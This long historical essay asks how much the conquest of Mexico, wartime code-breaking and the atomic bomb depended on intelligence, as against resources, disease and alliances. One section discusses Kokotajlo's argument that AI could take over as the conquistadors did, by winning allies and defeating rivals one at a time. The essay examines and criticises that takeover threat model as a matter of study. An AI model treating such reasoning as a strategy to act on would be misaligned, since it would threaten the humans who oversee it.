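The force that came to arrest Cortés had brought smallpox from Cuba. The disease moved inland over the summer and reached Tenochtitlan in September or October, when no living Spaniards were left in the city. It killed Cuitláhuac after he had ruled for 80 days. It also killed Maxixcatzin and the lord of Chalco, whose people later fought for Cortés.

Estimates of the death toll vary. The historian Francis Brooks argued that the outbreak was mild, as smallpox usually was in Europe at the time. McCaa reread the Spanish and Nahuatl sources and concluded that Brooks had misread them. He thinks between a tenth and a half of the population died, perhaps near the middle of that range. Estimates of 90% describe the decline in the worst-hit regions over the whole century, which included later epidemics, forced labour and heavy taxes.

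Most Spaniards had caught smallpox as children and were immune. Nobody in Mexico was immune, so adults and children fell ill together and no one could bring them food or water. McCaa uses figures from an epidemic among the Hopi in 1898–99 to show how much nursing can matter. Of 421 patients who accepted nursing, 24 (6%) died. In a smaller settlement that refused it, 163 people (74%) died. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large. A fifteenth-century Spanish medical manual already recommended water, broth and fruit for smallpox. The Mexica had never seen the disease and could not have known how to nurse it, however intelligent they were.

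The epidemic also weakened the Mexica politically. A new Mexica ruler normally established his authority by raiding subject towns. Cuitláhuac's young successor, Cuauhtémoc, had no time to do so, and Cortés won over those towns one by one. Cortés wrote that when local lords died of smallpox, their people asked him to appoint successors. He had an obvious motive to claim this, but if it is even partly true, he gained influence from a disease that killed his allies as well as his enemies.

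### Thirteen ships and a canal

The Mexica had won in 1520 partly because they controlled the lake, so Cortés had thirteen brigantines built, small ships that could carry cannon and break through lines of canoes. Tlaxcalan porters carried them overland in pieces to Texcoco, near the shore. Local people then dug a canal about twelve feet wide and deep, so that the builders could assemble the ships out of the enemy's reach. In the letter quoted in Fitch's *Cortes Constructs Brigantines as Crucial Weapon* (2004), Cortés says that 8,000 people worked on the canal every day for 50 days. That is 400,000 days of labour, more than his own force could have supplied in a year.

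When the brigantines were ready, on 28 April 1521, Cortés counted 86 horsemen, 118 archers and musketeers, just over 700 foot soldiers with swords, and 18 cannon. The siege of Tenochtitlan began on 26 May. The brigantines protected the causeways and helped to cut off the city's food and water.

The attackers could still have failed. In one assault, the Mexica drove them back along a causeway so crowded and muddy that horses could not stay upright. The Mexica sacrificed captured Spaniards in view of their companions. But the city was losing allies. Fitch's *Cortes Wins New Indian Allies* (2004) quotes Cortés on the people of Xochimilco and some Otomí villages, who joined him during the fighting. Other lake towns followed, partly because warriors from Chalco were raiding them. Tenochtitlan fell on 13 August, largely in ruins.

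Cortés thus fought for the same city twice, about a year apart:

| | June 1520 | May–August 1521 |
|---|---|---|
| Spaniards | Probably over 1,000 | About 900 |
| Indigenous allies | Thousands, mainly Tlaxcalans | 80,000–200,000, from many cities |
| Ships on the lake | None | 13 |
| Smallpox in the capital | Not yet | Epidemic the previous autumn |
| Result | Mexica drove the Spaniards out | Mexica surrendered |

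The Spaniards were no more intelligent in 1521 than in 1520, and there were probably fewer of them. They had steel, horses and guns both times. None of these factors can explain why they lost in 1520 and won in 1521. The ships, the wider alliance and the epidemic are more plausible explanations, but all three came between the two battles, so comparing the battles cannot show how much each contributed.

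### Steel, horses and numbers

Spanish weapons mattered, though people disagree about which. An extract from Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012), plays down firearms because they were few and slow to load, and the powder got too damp to fire. Restall considers the steel sword worth more than a horse, a gun and a war dog together. It was less brittle than Mexica obsidian weapons, so a swordsman could fight for hours and suffer only light wounds. A review in Times Higher Education, *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, finds him less convincing here and gives more weight to the other Spanish weapons.

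Kokotajlo ranks horses first, followed by steel armour and steel weapons, and wonders whether the ships mattered more than any of them. He notes that many Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for local cotton armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good.

The table uses Kokotajlo's ranges for the indigenous armies. Such figures are very uncertain.

| At the siege of 1521 | Spaniards | Their allies | Mexica and their allies |
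|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 900–1,000 | 80,000–200,000 | 80,000–300,000 |
| Main equipment | Steel swords, 86 horses, 16–18 cannon, 13 ships | Obsidian weapons, cotton armour, canoes | Obsidian weapons, cotton armour, about 400 boats |
| Knowledge of the country | Little at first | Extensive | Extensive |
| Smallpox | Mostly immune | Many deaths | Many deaths |

Lanchester's laws give an idea of how much the allies mattered. If 1,000 Spaniards had faced 80,000 warriors alone, each Spaniard would have had to fight as effectively as 80 warriors under the linear law, or 6,400 under the square law, and no sword gives that large an advantage. But the Spaniards had 100,000 allies, whose army was roughly equal to the enemy's, so a thousand well-armed men and a fleet could decide the outcome.

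Persuading an enemy to change sides also helps more than killing him. Suppose each side has 100,000 warriors. If one side kills 20,000 of the other's, it outnumbers them 100,000 to 80,000, or 1.25 to one. If those 20,000 join it instead, it outnumbers the rest 120,000 to 80,000, or 1.5 to one.

### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo argued that a small group can take over without overwhelming technology, because it never has to be stronger than everyone else combined. He thought that people who assume otherwise underrate the danger from AI. In his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes conquest as a largely diplomatic process in which the conqueror defeats one rival, gains allies from the victory and uses them against the next.

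Kokotajlo gives two more examples from the same period. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor at a meeting and began a conquest that took decades to finish. Between 1506 and 1513, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque captured ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. He thinks three such successes from the same part of Europe within thirty years are too many to explain by luck or a single genius.

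Kokotajlo accepts that technology was important but denies that it was enough. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and gone home, even though they knew the country far better. He concludes that the Spaniards also had more "strategic and diplomatic cunning", and attributes this to experience. They had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean. Pizarro consulted Cortés before setting out, while the Incas had heard nothing of what had happened in Mexico.

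The thought experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. Those 500 warriors would also have lacked immunity to smallpox and any prospect of help from overseas, and their neighbours might have had old grudges against them. The Spaniards could therefore have done better than such a group without being more cunning.

### Disease, reinforcements and failed expeditions

Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that Kokotajlo had neglected disease. He replied that even if 90% of the population had died, the survivors would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. His critics answered that a society that loses 90% of its people loses more than 90% of its power, because its chain of command collapses. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three long histories.

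He had written down his expectations before he began reading. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he reports that smallpox also ravaged Tlaxcala. He estimates that without the disease, Cortés would have had at least a 10% chance of winning, and possibly more than 50%, mainly because Cortés had already ruled Mexico for several months before it arrived.

That reason depends heavily on Cortés's word. Kokotajlo was relying on a nineteenth-century history of the conquest, and Restall argues that such histories repeat what Cortés told the king. Even if Cortés ruled through Moctezuma, he had lost control by the end of June 1520, and his only lasting victory came after the epidemic. His early success is therefore weak evidence that he could have won without smallpox, though the timing doesn't prove that he needed it. Albuquerque is a better example for Kokotajlo because he had no epidemic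 to help him, but he was taking ports from the sea with excellent ships, which is much easier than governing an empire.

Kokotajlo also writes that the conquests went ahead more or less without support from home. Cortés's largest reinforcement was a force that had come to arrest him. But before the siege, he reminded his troops that they had reached Texcoco with only 40 horses and that ships had since brought more horses, men and arms. By then he had more than twice as many horses.

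Failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones, according to Restall. Early attempts to conquer Yucatán failed, as did a journey into the Amazon. When someone asked about this at his talk, Kokotajlo said that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas and starved, and that Cortés and Pizarro nearly did the same. The failures are consistent with his claim, which was only that such conquests are "occasionally possible". But they make it harder to credit Spanish skill for the successes, since the men who failed had the same kind of swords and much the same experience.

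The Aztecs' political organization probably also mattered. One reader pointed out that the Spaniards did much worse against the Maya, who had many small states. In an empire, an invader can capture the capital and recruit resentful subjects.

### Experience and intelligence

Nothing in this history shows that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Mexica. The Spaniards' steel, ships and horsemanship were physical advantages that came from cumulative culture, and Cortés invented none of them. Experience of earlier conquests is closer to intelligence because it helps people predict and plan, but someone of ordinary ability can have a lot of it.

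The Mexica learned quickly too. Kokotajlo was surprised by how good their information about Cortés was from the moment he arrived. They destroyed his first three ships before he could use them, and their attack on the causeways nearly defeated him. Kokotajlo thinks their biggest mistake was never quite mastering the use of long pikes against cavalry. They had two years to learn how to fight an unfamiliar kind of army, and an epidemic struck midway through.

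Restall doubts that Cortés was even an unusually able leader, and thinks the captains under him made the important decisions in Mexico. Before 1519 Cortés had been a follower in other men's expeditions, and his later ventures in Honduras and California went badly. Looking at his record elsewhere is a sensible way to check whether his success came from ability, though he had no Tlaxcalans to help him in Honduras or California.

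The ships are the best evidence of Spanish ingenuity. Europeans already knew how to build them, but carrying a fleet overland to besiege an island was a new response to the defeat of 1520. It turned the lake from the city's defence into a weakness. The plan also required Tlaxcalan porters, and thousands of people to dig the canal.

### Who was using whom

Alliances affected the war more than any weapon did, and indigenous leaders proposed or chose most of them. The ruler of Cempoala suggested the first. Xicotencatl the Elder argued for the alliance with Tlaxcala, and Maxixcatzin saved it when Cortés had little left to offer. Restall describes the final siege as a war between Nahua factions, in which leading families in Texcoco abandoned the Mexica and joined Tlaxcala. McCaa quotes a military history's judgment that Cortés's victory was "more political than military".

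The Tlaxcalans exploited their alliance with the Spaniards at least as much as the Spaniards did. They had fought the Mexica for decades, and their plan succeeded in 1521, when they helped to destroy Tenochtitlan alongside a thousand Spaniards. Cañizares-Esguerra adds that local lords led massacres of their own, and criticises Restall for writing as if only the Spaniards were cruel.

Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler won by playing the quarrelling Spaniards off against one another. He thinks cunning is part of the answer, but events after 1521 seem to explain more. More Spaniards kept arriving by ship, while epidemics in 1545 and 1576 killed a large share of the people who might have resisted them. Even so, the Spaniards needed the rest of the century to conquer what is now Mexico, and at first they governed mostly through local nobles.

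The Spaniards also knew that by 1520 disease and forced labour had almost wiped out the native people of the Caribbean islands, where Cortés had lived for fifteen years. Their Tlaxcalan allies probably did not know this, and had to judge the newcomers by the few hundred men in front of them, who looked far less dangerous than the Mexica. University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico* describes a painted manuscript that Tlaxcala sent to the Spanish Crown after the conquest, which recorded its help in the war and asked that it be excused from paying tribute.

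## Code-breaking in the Second World War

By the second half of 1941, British code-breakers were reading many of the German forces' radio messages. Britain could therefore judge those forces partly by what their commanders wrote to one another, whereas the Tlaxcalans could judge the Spaniards only by what they saw of them. Information about the enemy, which soldiers call "intelligence", is a perceptual advantage rather than a mental ability. The British produced the information from the most important enemy ciphers at Bletchley Park, a country house north-west of London, and code-named it Ultra.

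### How Enigma worked

German forces enciphered much of their radio traffic on Enigma, an electrical machine about the size of a typewriter. When the operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard, three rotors and a reflector, then back through the rotors and plugboard to light a lamp showing the cipher letter. At least one rotor turned with every key press, so the same letter typed twice usually came out differently. At the receiving end, an operator whose machine had the same settings typed in the cipher text and read the original message from the lamps.

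An army operator put three of five rotors into the machine, which allowed 60 orders. The three rotors had 26³ = 17,576 starting positions. Ten cables on the plugboard swapped ten pairs of letters, and the number of ways to connect them was

26! / (6! × 10! × 2¹⁰) ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁴

Multiplying the three numbers gives about 1.6 × 10²⁰ settings. A machine that tried a million a second would need five million years to try them all, and the Germans changed the settings every day.

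A large number of possible settings does not make a cipher safe. A puzzle cipher in which each letter always stands for the same other letter has 26! ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ settings, more than Enigma had, yet people solve it with a pencil by counting how often each letter appears. Enigma's turning rotors hid these letter frequencies, so the code-breakers had to find other regularities. Polish mathematicians found the first of these in the 1930s and shared their methods with Britain and France in 1939.

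### Guessed words and the bombe

Because of the reflector, Enigma could never encipher a letter as itself. This helped the code-breakers use a "crib", a piece of German they expected a message to contain, such as *Wettervorhersage* (weather forecast). They slid the crib along the cipher text and rejected any position where a letter lined up with itself. With a 16-letter crib, they could reject nearly half of the wrong positions this way.

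A crib also made it unnecessary to try all the plugboard connections. Let P(x) be the letter that the plugboard swaps with x, and Sᵢ the effect of the rotors and reflector on the i-th letter of the crib. If Enigma turns x into y at that point, then

P(y) = Sᵢ(P(x))

Suppose A becomes B at the first letter, B becomes C at the second, and C becomes A at the third. Combining the three equations gives

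P(A) = S₃(S₂(S₁(P(A))))

The only unknown part of the plugboard is now A's partner, which has 26 possibilities. If the rotors are in the wrong position, each possibility has about one chance in 26 of satisfying the equation by accident. A crib with several such loops gives several tests. With L loops, the expected number of false solutions for one rotor order is

17,576 × 26 / 26ᴸ = 26⁴⁻ᴸ

so four loops leave about one.

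The bombe, an electromechanical machine that Alan Turing designed and Gordon Welchman improved, carried out these tests. It ran through all 17,576 positions in about 20 minutes and stopped at any that passed. Welchman's improvement used the fact that if the plugboard swaps A with K, it must also swap K with A. This exposed more contradictions, so shorter cribs were enough.

Mathematics was only part of the work. In his talk *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, Hinsley (1993), a historian who had worked at Bletchley, recalled that its staff grew from about 120 in 1939 to about 7,000 at the beginning of 1944. The code-breakers also relied on German operators' mistakes and, for the naval and army ciphers, on material that British forces had captured. Hinsley thought the Germans were "almost right" to believe Enigma was secure, because they could not have expected anyone to build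 the machinery to break it. But Bletchley could not read the old-fashioned book ciphers that the Italian forces introduced in 1940.

This makes it hard to attribute Bletchley's success to cleverer individuals. Germany also had able code-breakers, but Hinsley noted that only Britain had put all its code-breakers in one organisation. Bletchley is better evidence for the value of collective intelligence, supported by money and captured codebooks.

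### Steering convoys around U-boats

The crew of a U-boat, a German submarine, could see only as far as the horizon, so Admiral Karl Dönitz spread his U-boats in long lines across the Atlantic convoy routes. When one found a convoy, he directed the others to it by radio, and the British learned where the lines were from those messages. According to HistoryNet, Rodger Winn and about three dozen staff in London marked U-boat positions with coloured pins on a huge chart. They estimated where the U-boats were heading and recommended new courses for the convoys.

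Suppose a convoy can cross anywhere along a 1,200-mile front, and each U-boat can watch 15 miles of it. Twenty U-boats watch 300 miles, so a convoy that doesn't know their positions meets them one time in four, while one that does can go around them. Sixty U-boats would intercept three in four uninformed convoys, but an informed convoy could still use the remaining gap. Eighty would cover the whole front, so knowing their positions would no longer help a convoy avoid them.

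Bletchley broke the naval Enigma in June 1941. *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992) reports that U-boats sank an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month from March to June and 120,000 tons a month in the second half of the year. Hinsley cited a calculation that this intelligence saved about 350 ships. The decrypts helped the British steer convoys away from U-boats, but losses also fell because Germany sent 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, to the Mediterranean. It did so partly because code-breaking had helped the British sink so many Axis supply ships there.

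Using the information risked giving away its source. The Germans noticed that they had more U-boats at sea but were sighting fewer convoys. British pilots told German interrogators about a miraculous radar that could detect submerged submarines hundreds of miles away, and a German inquiry concluded that Enigma was safe. In the Mediterranean, the British could attack a supply ship only after an aircraft or submarine had been seen to "find" it. Hinsley said that the Axis came to believe Britain had 400 submarines there, when it had 25.

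### Losses with and without the decrypts

On 1 February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic U-boats a new version of Enigma with a fourth rotor. This multiplied the number of starting positions by 26, so a 20-minute search on a bombe would have taken nearly nine hours. Bletchley could not read the cipher again until December. In October, British sailors had taken codebooks from a sinking U-boat, U-559, and two of the sailors drowned when it went down. The codebooks provided the cribs Bletchley needed.

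| Period | Could Bletchley read the Atlantic U-boat cipher? | Tons sunk by U-boats per month | U-boats lost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–June 1941 | Only from June | 282,000 | 3 |
| July–December 1941 | Yes | 120,000 | 4 |
| January 1942 | Yes | 327,000 | 3 |
| February–November 1942 | No | 561,000 | 8 |
| December 1942–February 1943 | From mid-December | 298,000 | 10 |
| March 1943 | With a gap of about nine days | 627,000 | 15 |
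| April–May 1943 | Mostly | 296,000 | 28 |
| June–December 1943 | Mostly | 114,000 | 20 |

Losses were almost five times as high during the ten months when Bletchley could not read the cipher as in the second half of 1941. But they had already nearly trebled in January 1942, when Bletchley could still read it. The United States had entered the war in December, and U-boats had begun to attack ships sailing alone along its coast, where Winn had no convoys to redirect.

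*The Battle of the Atlantic*, a British naval history, reports that losses fell when the Americans introduced convoys on their east coast, and again when they did the same in the Caribbean. Bletchley still couldn't read the U-boat cipher, so convoys reduced losses even without decrypts. The number of operational U-boats was also growing, from about 90 in January 1942 to more than 200 by the end of the year.

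During the same ten months, according to navyhistory.au, German code-breakers had success against British naval ciphers, including the one that many Atlantic convoys used. The Allies lost information about the U-boats while the U-boats gained information about the convoys, so it is impossible to separate the two effects using the loss figures.

The best evidence for the value of the decrypts comes from the autumn and winter, after the U-boats had returned to the main convoy routes. Hinsley reports that convoy losses rose sharply while the cipher was unreadable. They fell after Bletchley broke it, although the number of U-boats kept rising. Winter storms probably also contributed to the fall.

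In March 1943, 39 U-boats attacked two convoys and sank 22 of their 110 ships for the loss of one U-boat. The Germans had just replaced a weather codebook that supplied Bletchley Park with cribs, the guessed plaintext it used to break the U-boat cipher, and Bletchley could not read that cipher for about nine days. Hinsley instead emphasised that there were now too many U-boats for convoys to avoid.

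The Allies therefore fought the U-boats instead. Long-range aircraft began to cover the middle of the ocean, where U-boats had been safe from air attack. Escort ships had better radar and equipment for locating U-boats from their radio signals, and naval groups with small aircraft carriers hunted the U-boats. In May the Germans lost 41 U-boats, and Dönitz withdrew the rest from the North Atlantic. Bletchley could read the cipher for much of March as well as in May, so decrypts alone cannot explain why the U-boats went from winning to losing. Hinsley gave Ultra sole credit for steering convoys out of danger, but called it only one of several causes of the victory in 1943.

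### Crete

On 20 May 1941, German troops landed on Crete by parachute and glider. Two weeks earlier, Bletchley had warned Cairo and Crete that parachutists would seize the airfields at Maleme, Retimo and Heraklion, more troops would then arrive by air, and others would follow by sea. A message on 19 May gave the date. The Allies had about 42,000 men on the island under General Bernard Freyberg, a New Zealander, and Germany landed about 22,000.

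The first day went badly for the Germans, who suffered more than 1,800 casualties. That night Lieutenant-Colonel Leslie Andrew withdrew his battalion from the hill above Maleme airfield, wrongly believing that the enemy had overrun two of his companies. The Germans occupied the hill unopposed, and soon about 20 transport planes an hour were landing at the airfield. The Allies finished evacuating on 1 June.

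The Germans won narrowly. Beevor, in *Crete*, thinks that if a single platoon had still been in place beside the airfield the next morning, the German commander would have had to admit defeat.

Historians have several explanations for the defeat:

- **Weak forces.** Perlberg (1992), in *Intelligence Lessons Learned From The Battle For Crete May 1941*, notes that most of the British and Australian troops had left their heavy weapons behind in Greece. Many of the Greek soldiers had no weapons at all. There was no fighter protection, and Richter (2013), in *Operation Mercury, the Invasion of Crete*, considers German control of the air one of the two main reasons for the result.
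- **Poor communications.** Some battalions had one radio, and the first bombing raid cut the telephone lines. Once the battle began, Freyberg knew less about his own battalions than he had known about the German plan. Perlberg mentions a judgment that another 100 radios could have saved Crete.
- **Slow leadership.** Richter's other main reason is that German junior officers acted without waiting for orders. At Maleme, one Allied battalion did most of the fighting while its neighbours stayed where they were.
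- **Misinterpretation.** Freyberg kept many troops on the coast to meet an invasion by sea. Perlberg repeats an earlier writer's verdict that he "got the message, but not the meaning".

The last charge is not entirely fair. *The Battle of Crete 1941* compares the decrypts with what Freyberg received. The first warning followed the German message closely, but a summary on 13 May mixed in London's own estimates without marking them. It predicted that 10,000 men would come by sea. Only two battalions set out, mostly in small sailing boats, and the Royal Navy stopped both. Freyberg's headquarters also understood how important the airfields were. In its assessment of 12 May, it concluded, "If the aerodromes hold out, as they will, the whole plan will fail."

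Freyberg's son gave another reason why so many troops stayed near the beaches. He wrote in *The truth about Crete* (The Spectator, 1991) that General Archibald Wavell, the commander in Cairo, had forbidden Freyberg to act on information that came only from Ultra, in case the Germans guessed its source. A surviving letter supports the claim that Wavell told Freyberg about Ultra, and Perlberg also mentions the restriction. But the claim that Freyberg asked to move his troops and Wavell refused depends largely on what Freyberg told his son many years later.

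The decrypts may have made little difference to the fighting. British officers had already identified the airfields as likely targets in 1940, and *The Battle of Crete 1941* argues that Freyberg mostly kept his predecessors' plans. He did not learn from Ultra how badly the first day of the battle had gone for the Germans, at a time when a counter-attack might have succeeded. An Australian unit on the island was intercepting uncoded German reports from Maleme, but these seem not to have affected his decisions. NZHistory's *The Controversies* points out that even a faster counter-attack might have failed, because the Allies planned to use only two battalions.

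The decrypts did influence the decision to fight. Richter thinks Churchill saw them as a chance to hit back after the defeat in Greece, and that Crete would have fallen without a battle if he had not insisted on fighting. Advance knowledge may therefore have drawn Britain into a battle that its forces were too weak to win. The Germans had much worse information and expected few defenders, but they won because they controlled the air and exploited a single mistake.

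### Hinsley and Keegan

The military historian John Keegan used Crete as one of his main cases in *Intelligence in War* (2003), which argues that information about the enemy seldom decides a war. "It is force, not fraud or forethought, that counts," he wrote, as quoted in Warner's review of the same title. Keegan also considered code-breaking in the Atlantic only "one factor among many", according to Carr (2003), in *Only one factor among many*.

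The Mediterranean campaign is good evidence for Keegan's view. In 1941 the British learned from decrypts when Axis supply ships were sailing to North Africa, and aircraft and submarines sank many of them. German air attacks then put the British base on Malta out of action, and Hinsley writes that this "cancelled out the value of the shipping decrypts". The British still knew where many of the ships were but could no longer sink them. Hinsley also thought that Ultra mattered less at the battle of Alamein in October 1942 than Britain's roughly five-to-one advantage in tanks and aircraft.

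Keegan's argument is much weaker for the Atlantic in 1941. Luttwak (2004), in *A fight between spies and might*, objects that finding or avoiding U-boats depended above all on reading German signals. He exaggerates when he adds that one destroyer with good information could achieve more than a hundred without it. But a convoy that sails around a line of U-boats has achieved its aim without a fight, so force does not always decide the outcome. Warner adds that Keegan ignores the information that national leaders use to set policy.

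Hinsley estimated in 1993 that Ultra shortened the war in Europe by at least two years and probably by four. He accepted that the Allies would have won without it, because the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were together much stronger than Germany. His reasoning was as follows:

1. Without Ultra, the German general Erwin Rommel would have taken Egypt in 1942, delaying the Allied conquest of North Africa by at least a year.
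2. If the Allies had given up on North Africa and prepared to invade France instead, U-boats would have sunk too many of the ships they needed.
3. By 1945 Germany would have had stronger coastal defences and new weapons, so the Normandy landings could not have taken place before 1946.
4. The advance into Germany would then have taken longer than it did in 1944–45.

The first two steps are plausible, but the total is far less certain. It assumes that the Allies would not have found other ways to protect their ships, such as sending long-range aircraft to the Atlantic earlier, and that the war would have continued until the western Allies reached Germany. The Soviet army might have defeated Germany first, a possibility that Hinsley raised in 1992 but said nobody could assess. He also left out the atomic bomb, although he thought the Allies might well have used it on Germany. Ultra probably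 shortened the war, but nobody can say with confidence by how much.

Hinsley and Keegan both thought the Allies needed greater force to win, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest. They differ over how much information added to that force. Before the Normandy landings in June 1944, the Allies had located 58 German divisions in the west, with only two errors that affected the fighting. One was that they did not know exactly where near Caen the 21st Panzer Division was. Hinsley considered this gap the decisive reason the Allies failed to take Caen in the first two days.

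## The atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is the strongest military example of thought changing how a contest is won. Code-breaking helped the Allies use the forces they already had, whereas the bomb gave them a new kind of force. On 6 August 1945 a single American bomber destroyed most of Hiroshima, damage that the US Strategic Bombing Survey later estimated would have taken 220 bombers carrying ordinary bombs. Seven years earlier, nobody had known how to release so much energy from so little material.

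### From the chain reaction to fission

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who was living in Britain, thought of a way to release the energy in atomic nuclei on a large scale. If a neutron, one of the particles that make up nuclei, struck a nucleus and knocked out more than one neutron, each of these could strike another nucleus, and the number of neutrons would grow exponentially in a chain reaction. Szilard knew of no element that would behave this way, but he transferred his patent on the idea to the British Navy to keep it secret.

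*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes how scientists took four years to recognise that uranium nuclei had been split. Enrico Fermi's team in Rome split them in 1934 but thought they had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nuclei might be breaking apart, but she had no proof and few people took notice. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that the nuclei were splitting. Within weeks, the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory of the process, called fission.

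After that, the chain reaction was easy to think of. In the previous six years, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of it. When news of fission spread in January 1939, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California each had the idea within about a week. Szilard begged his colleagues not to publish. Joliot-Curie's team published anyway, reporting in April that fission released enough neutrons to keep a chain reaction going. By the end of that month, German officials had held a secret meeting about fission.

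### Kilograms instead of tons

A chain reaction dies out if too many neutrons escape through the surface of the uranium. In a sphere of radius r, the number of neutrons produced grows with the volume (r³), while the number that escape grows with the surface area (r²). A small sphere loses too many, but a large enough one can explode. The critical mass is the mass at which production and losses balance.

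In May 1939 Francis Perrin, a colleague of Joliot-Curie, estimated the critical mass of uranium at 44 tons, or 13 tons inside a shell that reflected neutrons back. No aircraft of the time could have carried a bomb that heavy.

Early in 1940 Frisch, by then a refugee in Birmingham, asked another refugee physicist there, Rudolf Peierls, what would happen in a lump of pure uranium-235. This light form of uranium makes up only 0.7% of the natural metal. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, reasoned that nearly every neutron that hit one of its nuclei would cause fission, even a fast one. The average distance a neutron travels before a hit is

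λ = 1 / (nσ)

where n is the number of nuclei per cubic centimetre and σ is the target area of each. They assumed a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, which gives n = 3.8 × 10²², and guessed that σ was 10⁻²³ cm². That makes λ about 2.6 cm. Their theory put the critical radius at 0.8λ, or 2.1 cm, so the critical mass was

(4/3)π × 2.1³ × 15 ≈ 600 grams

in a ball the size of a golf ball.

Fast neutrons also made the reaction quick enough for a bomb. Frisch and Peierls calculated that one neutron could lead to the fission of a kilogram of uranium in less than a quarter of a millionth of a second. Slow neutrons would take at least 25,000 times as long, so the uranium would blow itself apart before the reaction could finish, with no more force than an ordinary explosive.

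The estimate of 600 grams was far too low. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, gives the modern value as about 46 kg and explains that the two men had overestimated σ. Their radius was about four times too small, and because mass depends on the cube of the radius, their mass was nearly 80 times too small. Even so, the error mattered much less than the change from tons to kilograms. They thought a plant with 100,000 separating tubes could produce 100 grams of nearly pure uranium-235 a day. At that rate, the time needed for one bomb would be as follows:

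| Uranium-235 needed | Time to produce it |
|---|---|
| 1 kg, the size that Frisch and Peierls suggested | 10 days |
| 46 kg, the modern critical mass | 15 months |
| 13 tons | About 360 years |
| 44 tons | About 1,200 years |

A government could hope to produce 46 kg during a war, but not 13 tons. In an earlier paper, *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), Reed calls Frisch and Peierls's analysis "fundamentally sound" even though their number was wrong.

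The memorandum led the British government to set up the MAUD committee to study the bomb. The committee's report of July 1941 raised the estimate of the uranium-235 needed to 10 kg, and put the cost of a plant that could make ten bombs a year at $20 million. The American plants for the uranium bomb eventually cost more than 40 times as much. The low estimate may have helped the project, because governments might have hesitated longer if they had known the true cost.

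Even a correct idea had no effect until someone with authority acted on it. Lyman Briggs, who ran the small American programme, filed away the MAUD report without showing it to his scientists, who had not yet considered a bomb that used fast neutrons. Mark Oliphant, the head of Frisch and Peierls's department, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the British results, and both men pressed officials in Washington to act.

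### What insight could not supply

The two main forms of uranium are chemically identical, so the Americans had to separate them using their weight difference of about 1%. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, one huge plant pumped uranium gas through barriers with microscopic holes, which the lighter form passes through slightly faster. Another used magnets to bend beams of uranium, because the lighter form curves more sharply. At Hanford in Washington State, nuclear reactors turned ordinary uranium into plutonium, a new element that also works in a bomb.

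By Ord's count, the American programme cost $1.83 billion up to August 1945, about what the United States spent on the war every nine days. About 60% of the money went to Oak Ridge and 20% to Hanford. In June 1944 the project employed about 125,000 people, and around 500,000 worked on it at some point. The bomb came six and a half years after the discovery of fission, but more than 99% of the spending came in the last three of those years, after the government made the project a priority.

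Grace points out that the Manhattan Project was not finished almost immediately when John von Neumann, a mathematician of legendary ability, joined it. The budget shows why, since all the scientific work, including the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, came to about 8% of the cost. A genius who did all of that work instantly and for free would still have had to wait for the factories.

However, better ideas can also reduce the amount of factory work. Chemists can separate plutonium from uranium far more easily than engineers can separate two forms of uranium, but a plutonium bomb was much harder to design. The uranium bomb fired one piece of metal into another. Plutonium would have started to react too early in such a design, so explosives had to squeeze it evenly from all sides. Ord thinks this would probably have been impossible in time without von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky.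 With this problem solved, the plutonium route gave the Americans more bombs at about a third of the cost.

Engineers in the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to separate uranium in centrifuges, but gave up after running into practical problems. After the war, small teams made centrifuges work with fairly minor changes to existing engineering, and their machines were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. Better thinking could therefore have helped a great deal even in work that seemed to depend only on money and labour. Grace is right that one brilliant recruit did not replace 125,000 people, but someone who had found the right centrifuge design in 1942 might have made many of them unnecessary.

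### Why Germany did not build a bomb

Scientists in Germany had discovered fission, and by 1939 the German army had a secret project. Germany also had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's greatest physicists. But Nazi persecution had driven many scientists abroad, including Frisch, and some of them were now working on the Allied bomb.

The German team made serious mistakes. A reactor needs a material such as graphite to slow neutrons down. The Germans concluded from a faulty measurement, perhaps of an impure sample, that graphite would not work, so they relied on heavy water, a rare form of water, from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. They also arranged their uranium in layers for most of the war. Szilard had realised in 1939 that lumps spaced through the graphite would work better, and Fermi's team started a reactor of this kind in Chicago in December 1942. The Germans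 first tried spaced lumps in February 1945, and came close to a chain reaction a few weeks before Allied troops arrived.

Historians disagree about why the Germans never got further:

- Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the scientific side of the Allied investigation, argued in 1947 that they had misunderstood how a bomb would work and that Nazi rule had damaged German science.
- The journalist Thomas Powers argued in 1993 that Heisenberg deliberately steered the government away from a bomb.
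- The historian Paul Lawrence Rose replied in 1998 that Heisenberg was willing to build one but believed it would need tons of uranium-235.
- The historian Mark Walker emphasises a decision by the German army in early 1942, when officials concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war.

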